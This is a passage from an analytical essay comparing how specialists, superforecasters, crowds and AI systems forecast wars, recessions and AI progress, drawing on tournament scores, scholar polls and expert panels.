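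An average over all questions also can't show who does better on the few that end in a structural break. The 34.7% gap is an average over 139 questions, and Sell and colleagues' scores are overall averages too. Suppose that 14 of the 139 questions ended in a surprising change, and that on those 14 the project's pooled forecasts scored 0.3 worse than the analysts' market. The project would still have had the same overall lead if it scored about 0.12 better on the other 125. To test the claim about experts, researchers would have to mark in advance which outcomes would count as a break, then score those questions separately for specialists and generalists.

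Tetlock and colleagues' worry about their best long-range forecasters also applies to superforecasters. If last year was calm, some of the people who did best on that year's questions may simply be well suited to calm years.

### AI forecasters in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction websites, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and counts of violent events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions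 from prediction websites, which often concern one-off events and call for more judgment.

But the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them and warns that it becomes less reliable with time. If the world became harder to predict after 2024, the adjustment has to distinguish the effect of harder questions from that of worse forecasting. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

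Metaculus had people and machines answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In its spring contest, from January to April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score was

100 × ln(AI team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

The AI team averaged −1.25, so the professionals won, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. On yes-or-no questions, that score would mean the professionals typically gave the correct answer a probability about 1% higher than the AI team did, for example 70.9% against 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had averaged −20, which corresponds to a gap of about 22%.

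The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. Under this scoring rule, a team loses heavily when it gave the actual outcome a very low chance, so the questions that the AI team won by large margins would be a good place to look for changes that the professionals missed. They may also have been numerical questions, on which the AI team did better overall.

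Neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute reports how accurate people or machines were when an old pattern broke down. In its published instructions, Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most tournament questions, but it would make a forecaster slower to adjust after a structural break.

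Scott Alexander describes a similar limit in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). Alexander judged the best people and the best AI systems too close to rank, and trusted both on questions such as who will win the next election. Two AI forecasters then put the chance of an American–Chinese treaty to slow AI development, which Alexander supports, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander set these answers aside because the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well, but admitted that this looked like rejecting the forecasters the first time they disagreed.

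## How did specialists do on the wars and recessions they were watching?

An average over hundreds of tournament questions shows little about how specialists do when an old pattern fails. But for a few wars and a great many recessions, we have forecasts that specialists recorded shortly beforehand.

### Crimea, February 2014

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary surveys international relations scholars at American universities. In *TRIP Snap Poll I* (2014), Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues asked whether Russian military forces would intervene in Ukraine's political crisis. The poll ran from 24 to 27 February 2014. Of the 908 scholars who took part, 14% said yes, 57% said no, and 29% said they didn't know. On 28 February, Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea.

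Specialists did about as badly as the other scholars. Among 147 specialists in international security, 16% said yes and 61% said no. Among specialists in Russia and Eastern Europe, 13% said yes and 58% said no. Maliniak and colleagues report 27 regional specialists, which must be a slip, because no whole number of people out of 27 gives the 12.6% they report for "yes". Thirteen out of 103 does, and the other two percentages also fit a group of 103.

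Good Authority published a second analysis of the same answers that also counted scholars' secondary fields. On that definition, security and Russia specialists were slightly more likely than others to foresee the intervention. Scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions and "liberals", the school of thought that puts most trust in international law and institutions, were the least likely. Theory seems to have misled people most when they knew little about the subject. Among liberals and constructivists (a school that stresses shared norms), 15% of those who studied international law and organisations expected the intervention, against 7% of those who didn't. Tetlock had found the opposite pattern among his hedgehogs, whose long-range forecasts were especially weak in their own fields. The groups are small, and according to the analysis, even a group of conspiracy theorists would have appeared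 to forecast well on a single question like this.

American intelligence was surprised too. On 26 February two US officials told CNN that military intelligence saw no immediate sign that Russia was preparing to attack. The poll shows that specialists missed the intervention, but nobody asked a comparable group of generalists, so we can't tell whether anyone else would have predicted it.

The share of scholars who answered yes also doesn't show how likely they thought intervention was. If all 908 had put the chance at 30%, every one of them could reasonably have answered no. A 30% forecast would have been respectable for an event with so few precedents, but their answers would have looked the same if they had been certain Russia would stay out.

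### The winter before the invasion

The project asked a similar question eight years later, when Russia had more than 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border. For *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) asked 378 scholars between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022 whether Russia would use force in the next year against Ukrainian forces or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. This time 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% didn't know. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

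The question did not mention a full invasion. The economist Tyler Cowen points out in *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* that a limited operation, which many people were predicting at the time, would have been enough for a yes. So probably well below 56% of the scholars expected anything like the war that came.

Regional specialists again gave much the same answers as other scholars. Of 60 specialists in Russia or Eastern Europe, 36 said yes, 12 said no and 12 didn't know. *Poll* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues, 2022), an article in *Foreign Policy* magazine, reports that 60% of regional experts and 58% of other scholars said yes. The raw counts suggest about 55% for the other scholars, but 60 specialists are too few for either gap to mean much. Expertise in security made more difference. Among scholars with deep knowledge of the subject, 62% said yes,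 compared with 51% of those who didn't specialise in it. By a rough calculation, that gap is borderline statistically significant.

| Group and date | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scholars, February 2014 | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Russia and Eastern Europe specialists, February 2014 | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| All scholars, winter 2021–22 | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| Russia and Eastern Europe specialists, winter 2021–22 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

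The later poll also checked for false alarms, which most tests of this kind do not. Hendrix and colleagues asked the other half of their sample whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year. China did not attack. Only 11% of the scholars had said it would and 69% had said it would not, so they were evidently not predicting war wherever they saw tension.

Cowen still thinks the regional specialists did poorly. On 3 December 2021 the *Washington Post* reported, citing US intelligence, that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops. He thinks two reporters and their well-connected readers understood the situation better than the scholars. But he wrote this after the invasion, when it was easier to see which newspaper stories had been worth believing. The same post also credits Samuel Charap, a Russia specialist at the RAND Corporation, with getting it right in autumn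 2021.

### Weighing the costs for somebody else

Many of the best-known analysts, including scholars of war, military experts at think tanks and specialists on Russia, wrote that Russia would not launch a full invasion of Ukraine. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) covers their forecasts, mostly in English, from late 2021 to the day of the attack. Most had weighed costs and benefits. They argued that the Russian regime would not invade because heavy casualties, a hostile occupation, sanctions and isolation would threaten its hold on power. The head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research warned of "another Afghanistan".

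The analysts were right about the costs. They went wrong in moving from the costs to the decision, and a small invented example shows how. Suppose that a quick victory is worth 10 to a leader, a long war is worth −20, and staying out is worth 0. If p is the chance of a quick victory, attacking has an expected value of

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

which is above zero only if p is more than two-thirds. An analyst who correctly puts p at 30% gets −11 and forecasts peace. A leader who believes that p is 80% gets +4 and attacks. Both have done the sum correctly. A leader who likes to gamble might attack even at 60%, where the expected value is −2.

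Driedger and Polianskii think that the Russian regime had become more willing to take risks and was probably also wrongly certain about what would follow the full invasion of Ukraine. Driedger's earlier work found that the regime accepted more risk over time, across its operations in Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014, eastern Ukraine after that and the whole of Ukraine in 2022. Officials who later defected described a culture of telling the leadership what it wanted to hear, and Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, where governments froze them as soon as the war began.

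Good research had misled the analysts. Scholars had established that Russia's elite lived off the proceeds of corruption, that the regime put its own survival first, and that it had taken some care to limit the backlash from earlier operations, and each finding gave analysts reason to expect restraint. Nobody had yet measured whether the regime's tolerance for risk was rising, and Driedger's study of the trend came out only after the invasion. This roughly fits the claim that experts miss structural breaks, since knowing how Russia had behaved made its next step harder to foresee.

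It is less clear that knowing less would have helped. According to Driedger and Polianskii, the forecasters who did better considered several causes at once and stated their assumptions openly. One economist expected no invasion but added that the Kremlin might see benefits that outsiders couldn't. Driedger and Polianskii recommend combining theory with detailed knowledge of the country, and admit that they too had thought an invasion unlikely. Their "many, if not most" is an impression, because they looked for the most prominent opinions instead of taking a systematic sample.

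The record looks much better with a different choice of specialists. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) gathered 325 publications and media contributions by experts at four German research institutes and by four academics, from November 2021 to the eve of the war, and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. In mid-November, Carlo Masala of the Bundeswehr University in Munich considered an invasion likely. On 21 December, the military analyst Gustav Gressel wrote that Russia could launch a large-scale attack in January or February, and that Moscow was underestimating Ukraine's will to resist. The American analyst Rob Lee also judged a ground invasion likely, according to *Parsing the Evidence*, Russia Matters' survey of opinion from late January.

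Michaels set out to reconstruct warnings, so the account mostly leaves out experts who saw no danger. One exception is Dumitru Minzarari of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who on 16 December rated the risk of a large conventional invasion as very small. Many of the warnings of an attack were also conditional on Russia not getting what it demanded. Driedger and Polianskii found many specialists who were wrong and Michaels found many who were right, but neither study shows how large each group was.

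Officials in Berlin mostly agreed with the first group. Several told Michaels they had expected the severe consequences to deter Moscow from openly invading. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service arrived in Kyiv for talks the evening before the attack and reportedly had to leave by road, a 40-hour journey.

### Crowds, superforecasters and the public

Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade new Ukrainian territory in 2022, which set nearly as low a bar as the scholars' question. According to *Predicting a global catastrophe*, the forecast passed 50% on 18 January and 75% on 19 February. In between, it fell to about 44% at the end of January and did not settle above 50% until mid-February.

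By around 18 February, more than 900 people on Metaculus had forecast whether Russia would invade Ukraine. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*, a post promoting the site, gives their median as 79%. Metaculus also publishes a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records, and it stood at 65%. Russia did invade, so the plain median would have earned a Brier score of 0.04 that day and the weighted forecast 0.12 (lower is better). The forecasters with the best records were apparently more cautious than the rest on this question.

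Some superforecasters made the same mistake as the specialists. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022) two months into the war, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville recalled saying in January that an invasion probably wouldn't happen because it made no sense. He said other good forecasters had reasoned the same way, and called the error mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see things as you do. He changed his mind in February, when Russia began moving blood supplies and changing its conscription rules.

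Clay Graubard, the other guest, was much quicker to expect an invasion. Graubard put the chance at 62% on 1 January, lowered it during that month's talks between Russia and the United States, and raised it to 88% by the start of February and 99% a few days before the attack. At the peak, Graubard spent eight or nine hours a day on the question. Graubard was also studying for a master's degree in international relations, and credited a clear theory of what Russia, Ukraine and NATO each wanted. The case doesn't clearly support either specialists or tournament forecasters, because Graubard had the habits of a tournament forecaster and something close to a specialist's knowledge. The interviewer also invited Graubard after the invasion, when everybody knew whose forecasts had been most accurate.

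The scholars' answers, by contrast, changed little between mid-December and late January, which surprised Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues. Each scholar answered only once, so a steady average doesn't prove that individuals didn't update. And reacting to the news wasn't obviously better in January, when Graubard and Metaculus both moved in the wrong direction.

The American public gave almost the same answer as the scholars. On 24 January YouGov (2022) asked 4,428 adults whether Russia would invade Ukraine. MIT Center for International Studies' *US public prefers diplomacy over war on Ukraine* reports that 47% said yes, 15% said no, and 38% weren't sure. Leaving out the undecided, 76% of the public expected an invasion, compared with 74% of the scholars. YouGov found nearly the same split in mid-February, 45% to 16%. Euronews' *Ukraine crisis* (2022) reports that a late-January poll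 by the European Council on Foreign Relations found majorities expecting an invasion that year in six of the seven EU countries polled.

By late January the specialists and the public leaned towards expecting war, while the Metaculus crowd had slipped slightly below even odds and moved back above them in February. The public's good showing may not reflect much judgment, because the president and the newspapers were warning of an invasion, and anyone who always believed such warnings would have been right this time. The scholars also answered a question about Taiwan correctly, but these polls include no such check on the public.

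### Right about the attack, wrong about the war

American intelligence has the best record on the invasion itself. It missed Crimea in 2014, but in 2021 officials were describing the plan to reporters nearly twelve weeks before the attack. These specialists had access to secrets, which probably helped them more than their training did. Allies without that access had to decide whether to believe them, and some German officials told Michaels that they had been skeptical of the American warnings because they didn't know the sources.

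The agencies then misjudged the fighting. De Neufville recalled that the US government had supposedly expected Kyiv to fall within four days. Driedger and Polianskii say that security officials in both Washington and Moscow vastly overestimated Russia's strength relative to Ukraine's. De Neufville expected Ukraine to hold out longer than some people did but, with no outside knowledge to challenge the experts, mostly accepted their view that Russia would win.

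Forecasting crowds made the same error. *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Metaculus users put the chance that Kyiv would fall by April at 69% at the end of February and at 14% two weeks later. They corrected quickly, but only after the Russian advance had stalled. Their first forecast also erred in the opposite direction from the forecasts of peace, because they expected the collapse of a state that survived.

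The errors about whether Russia would attack and how the war would go were connected. Anyone who thought Russia would win easily had good reason to expect an invasion, but seeing how hard Ukraine would fight was a good reason to rule one out. To get both right, a forecaster had to believe that Ukraine would resist and that Moscow didn't know it. Gressel believed both in December 2021. Few others did, much as few analysts of the Soviet Union had believed both that Gorbachev was sincere and that the Soviet economy was failing.

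### Had Russia changed?

If Russia's willingness to use force had stayed the same, the invasion was a rare shock, and the forecasters who put it at 30% or 40% may have judged the odds correctly. Driedger found that each operation was riskier than the last, which suggests a gradual break. After a real shift, outcomes that used to be extreme should recur, and they did after 2008. But four operations in fourteen years is a very small sample, and Driedger measured the trend when its most dramatic point was already known.

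Even a gradual shift affects base rates. A forecaster who averaged Russia's behaviour since 2000 would have expected a limited operation, while one who extended the trend would have expected something larger than Crimea. Graubard raised a related problem with the base rate for invasions in general. The United States was the only superpower for about twenty years after the Cold War, and if invasions are more common when several powers compete, a rate drawn from those years is too low. Graubard's solution was to start from a higher rate, but there have been too few wars to estimate how much higher it should be.

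### Five recessions out of 153

Economists forecast growth every month for dozens of countries, and the outcomes are known within a year or two. An, Jalles and Loungani used this record to study 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which gave them 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. Their private forecasts were averages from Consensus Economics' surveys of economists, and their official forecasts came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

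Press accounts often repeat that economists had predicted only five of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. The paper confirms that figure for the consensus of private forecasters, and the IMF predicted six.

| Forecast made in | Recessions the private consensus foresaw | Its false alarms | Recessions the IMF foresaw | Its false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
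| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 |

In April of the year before, the consensus correctly predicted whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Always predicting "no recession" would have been right 1,153 times. Like Finley's tornado forecasts, the consensus was usually right but gave almost no warning. Even in October of the recession year, it still expected growth in 35 of the 153 recessions.

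All five early successes came in 2008 or later. They probably did not include the first shock of the financial crisis, because Ahir and Loungani (2014), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, found that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the preceding year. Some may have been predictions that a recession already under way would continue. Greece's output, for instance, fell every year from 2008 to 2013, and a fourth or fifth bad year is much easier to predict than the first.

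The figure of five in 153 may understate how aware economists were of the risk of recession. The researchers counted a recession as foreseen only if forecast growth was below zero. An economist who thought there was a 30% chance of a recession would usually still forecast modest growth, and would count as having missed it. Averaging many economists' forecasts also hides any individual who predicted a fall.

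### Bad news in instalments

Forecasters noticed trouble but lowered their forecasts only gradually. For recession years, the average consensus forecast was 5.9 percentage points too high in April of the year before and 4.8 points too high that October. The error fell to 2.0 points in April of the recession year and 0.4 that October.

A forecaster who uses all the available news should not be able to predict the next revision. An economist who forecasts 3% growth but expects to cut that to 1% by spring should already be forecasting 1%. An and colleagues tested this by comparing successive revisions across all the countries and years. When the private consensus forecast fell by one point between October and April, it typically fell by another 0.35 points by the next October. The IMF's forecast typically fell by another 0.21 points. The economist William Nordhaus had described this habit in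 1987 as breaking bad news to ourselves slowly.

Forecasters' habit of updating slowly was weaker in recession years. They cut their figures so much faster that An and colleagues could no longer detect a link between one revision and the next, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Slow updating is therefore clearest in calmer years. In a recession, economists start revising late, from a forecast close to the average, but then revise quickly.

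Part of the 5.9-point gap arises because researchers chose the years after seeing that output had fallen. Lerch and colleagues showed that even an ideal forecaster looks too optimistic when judged only on the worst outcomes. The test of revisions avoids this problem when it covers every year, so it is better evidence that economists adjust too slowly.

Economists missed booms as well. An and colleagues identified 175 years in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Forecasts for those years also began near the average, and even in December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 points too low. Forecasters consistently stay too close to normal, but someone who knows only this can't tell whether to expect a slump or a boom.

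### Why the bank and the IMF were wrong together

Private and official forecasters made nearly the same errors, with a correlation above 0.9. Ahir and Loungani found an equally close match between private forecasts and those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Central banks did no better. In August 1990, a month into an American recession, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that people who thought one had begun were "reasonably certain to be wrong."

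Ahir and Loungani give three possible reasons why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, because the data arrive late, the models are poor, or the recession is set off by a political crisis that nobody could foresee. They may lack the incentive, because wrongly predicting a recession can hurt their reputation more than correctly predicting one helps it. Or they may cling to their earlier views, as Nordhaus thought.

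Economists also missed booms, which weakens the theory that incentives explain their missed recessions, since they have less to fear from announcing good news too early. Private and official forecasters had similar records despite answering to different employers, which weakens it further. An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information as the explanation, and suggest that many economic models can't produce large swings away from a steady state. Castle and colleagues found the same weakness in models that return to an equilibrium. If everyone uses similar data and models, asking a second economist adds little. The results hardly changed when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, which might have been especially hard to foresee.

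Most of these recessions were not structural breaks. Economies are in recession 10% to 12% of the time, and growth normally returns. That base rate still applies, but economists failed to predict which years would be bad. The large sample therefore shows how poorly specialists predict recurring shocks, and is only indirect evidence about breaks. It also includes no generalists, because the IMF and the banks employ the same kind of expert, and nobody has scored outsiders on the same 1,306 cases.

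### The recession that never came

In late 2022 many economists expected the United States to fall into recession in 2023. Inflation had reached its highest level in four decades, the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates very quickly, and steep rate rises had often come before recessions. The economy grew in 2023 instead.

The forecast was unusual because economists rarely predict a recession that far ahead. In An and colleagues' data, the April consensus of private forecasters predicted a recession for the following year only 13 times, and eight of those were false alarms. In September 2009, after the financial crisis, forecasters expected recessions in eight countries the following year, but only three of those recessions occurred.

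An economist who put the chance of an American recession in 2023 at 60% made no clear mistake. But if the link between interest rates and recessions had weakened after the pandemic, specialists missed a structural break by expecting too much change. They expected a slump because they relied on past experience, as the claim about experts says they do. An investor who had concluded from the 153 recessions that economists are always too optimistic, and so raised the odds of a recession in 2023, would have been even further off.

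## Who foresaw the pace of AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress allow a direct comparison between specialists and generalists, which the records on recessions and Ukraine do not. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

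The tournament had 169 participants and lasted four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The experts came from different fields, so someone who worked on climate was an expert on carbon capture but not on AI.

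### Four AI results that few expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI systems' gold-level performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

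| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both AI specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the specialists gave the actual results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. If domain experts were more likely than outsiders to miss structural breaks, we would expect the superforecasters to have come closer.

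Neither group forecast the Olympiad result well. The specialists gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, where lower is better and answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A government that had relied on either group would have been unprepared for AI that good at mathematics by 2025.

The four results are also closer to one success than to four, like the questions that the Soviet collapse settled all at once. All four came from the rapid improvement of language models, and anyone who foresaw that would have done well on all of them. Treating the results as independent would imply that the specialists gave the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which overstates the evidence for the specialists.

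### Too much hope for hydrogen

On climate technology both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress, and the specialists' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

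In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. This helped their forecasts in AI, which advanced quickly, but hurt them in climate technology, which stalled. People who spend their careers on a technology may simply be more hopeful about it, in which case the AI specialists' better forecasts reflect optimism as much as insight. Two fields are too few to separate these explanations, and each had different specialists. But applying the AI results to climate by expecting faster progress there too would have made the climate forecasts worse.

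Specialists in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

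### A fast trend is not a break

Underestimating fast progress is a different mistake from missing a structural break. Suppose the longest job an AI system can finish, measured by the time a person would need, grew from one hour last year to two hours now. For next year, a forecaster who expects no change predicts two hours, one who expects the same gain again predicts three, and one who expects another doubling predicts four. If the result is four, the process hasn't changed, and the first two forecasters used the wrong rule for a series that was already growing. If the result is ten, the pace has changed, and all three missed a break.

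Yes-or-no questions can make a steady trend look like a break. If AI's Olympiad score rises by five points a year and gold takes 35 points, the answer to "has AI won gold?" stays no for years and then becomes yes, although the trend never changed. A forecaster who counts past gold medals will find a base rate of zero until AI wins its first.

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants, whether specialists or superforecasters, failed to beat either a no-change forecast or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

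People sometimes fail to extend a trend because the next step looks hard. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares a survey's median forecasts with the year's results on five tests. The forecasts were about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. They were fairly close on two other tests, one of using a computer and one of repairing software. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they were 20 percentage points too low. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suspects that some of them argued that the test was difficult instead of looking at the existing trend.

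The Epoch AI results also suggest that forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Those looking less than a year ahead were nearly right on most of these tests. The tournament's participants had to look two or three years ahead, and over that time a small error in the estimated growth rate compounds into a large error in the forecast.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts answer a new set of questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They include highly cited computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and researchers at policy organisations, chosen because governments would be likely to consult them. About 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public also answer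 the questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

Some members of the expert panel, such as economists who study wages, work only partly in the field being forecast. This has mattered little in practice, as Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In the first surveys, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but tended to expect less progress where they differed. The public expected even less. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%.

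Murphy and colleagues described three futures and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each best matched the progress of AI. In the "rapid" future, AI competes with the best human minds and can surpass them. The average expert's answer for that future was 23%. The paper's first release reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question asked experts to predict a share of the panel. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening.

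### Nine months of revisions

The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from its first, so it shows how much people had changed their minds. The question uses the writer Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century) and agriculture at level 9 (the millennium). Panelists gave probabilities for the level AI would reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average expected level among people who answered both surveys.

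| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. In 2025 superforecasters most often thought AI was likeliest to be a technology of the decade, and by 2026 they most often thought it was likeliest to be a technology of the century. This looks like the quick updating that tournaments reward, but superforecasters had also started from a lower estimate and had more to correct.

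Participants revised their forecasts in both directions, which can't be seen in the averages. About 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The institute does not intend to ever score this question, because the levels are a matter of opinion. The revisions are therefore evidence of what the panel came to believe, but judging whether it was right requires other evidence.

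By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect some AI milestones earlier than experts did. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier, with a median forecast of 2047 against 2050 for the experts.

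The median AGI dates of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Before giving dates, panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median was 80% in both groups. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that a median date implies gives the experts only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. By the same rough arithmetic, their chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

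### Forecasts that events overtook

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts looked too low within weeks. The spring survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for December were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

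A single model had covered 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of growth that experts expected by December, with more than seven months left. The experts had expected change, since their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours means doubling about every seven months. They had extended a trend and still been too cautious. But the record moves only when METR tests a new model, so it rises in jumps, and a jump soon after the survey opened is weaker evidence of the underlying pace than a whole year of results would be.

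A coding forecast became outdated even sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

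A reader of the report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The best single model's total therefore rose from one to five, while the number of problems solved by at least one AI system rose only from three to five. The experts clearly expected too little progress, but the jump in the top score overstates how much AI had improved in those few weeks.

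A wider review from October 2026 found errors in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. When these leaders said something would happen within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good estimate.

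Todd had a stake in the question, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although the review marks those forecasts as too slow as well. Still, the ranking matches the 2022 results, in which the people closest to the technology were less surprised. Company leaders also see models before the public does, an advantage no outsider could match. But they have commercial reasons to promise a lot, so it was sensible in 2025 to discount their forecasts, even though doing so led to a worse forecast.

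### AI and a million-dollar problem

The panel faced its clearest case of changed conditions in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers.

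On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the solution shows that they can "blow up", or produce infinite values. The solution came a week less than a year after the survey closed. At least half of the experts had put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Prize problem at 10% or less, even over a period more than twice as long.

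Many of the people with low forecasts reasoned from the base rate. They pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, and that some of the problems were more than a century old. At a constant rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one more within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

The table compares this rule with the median expert and with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel. Mayland explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

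| By the end of | One solution every 25 years, by anyone | Median expert, with AI's help | Mayland, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% | 80% |

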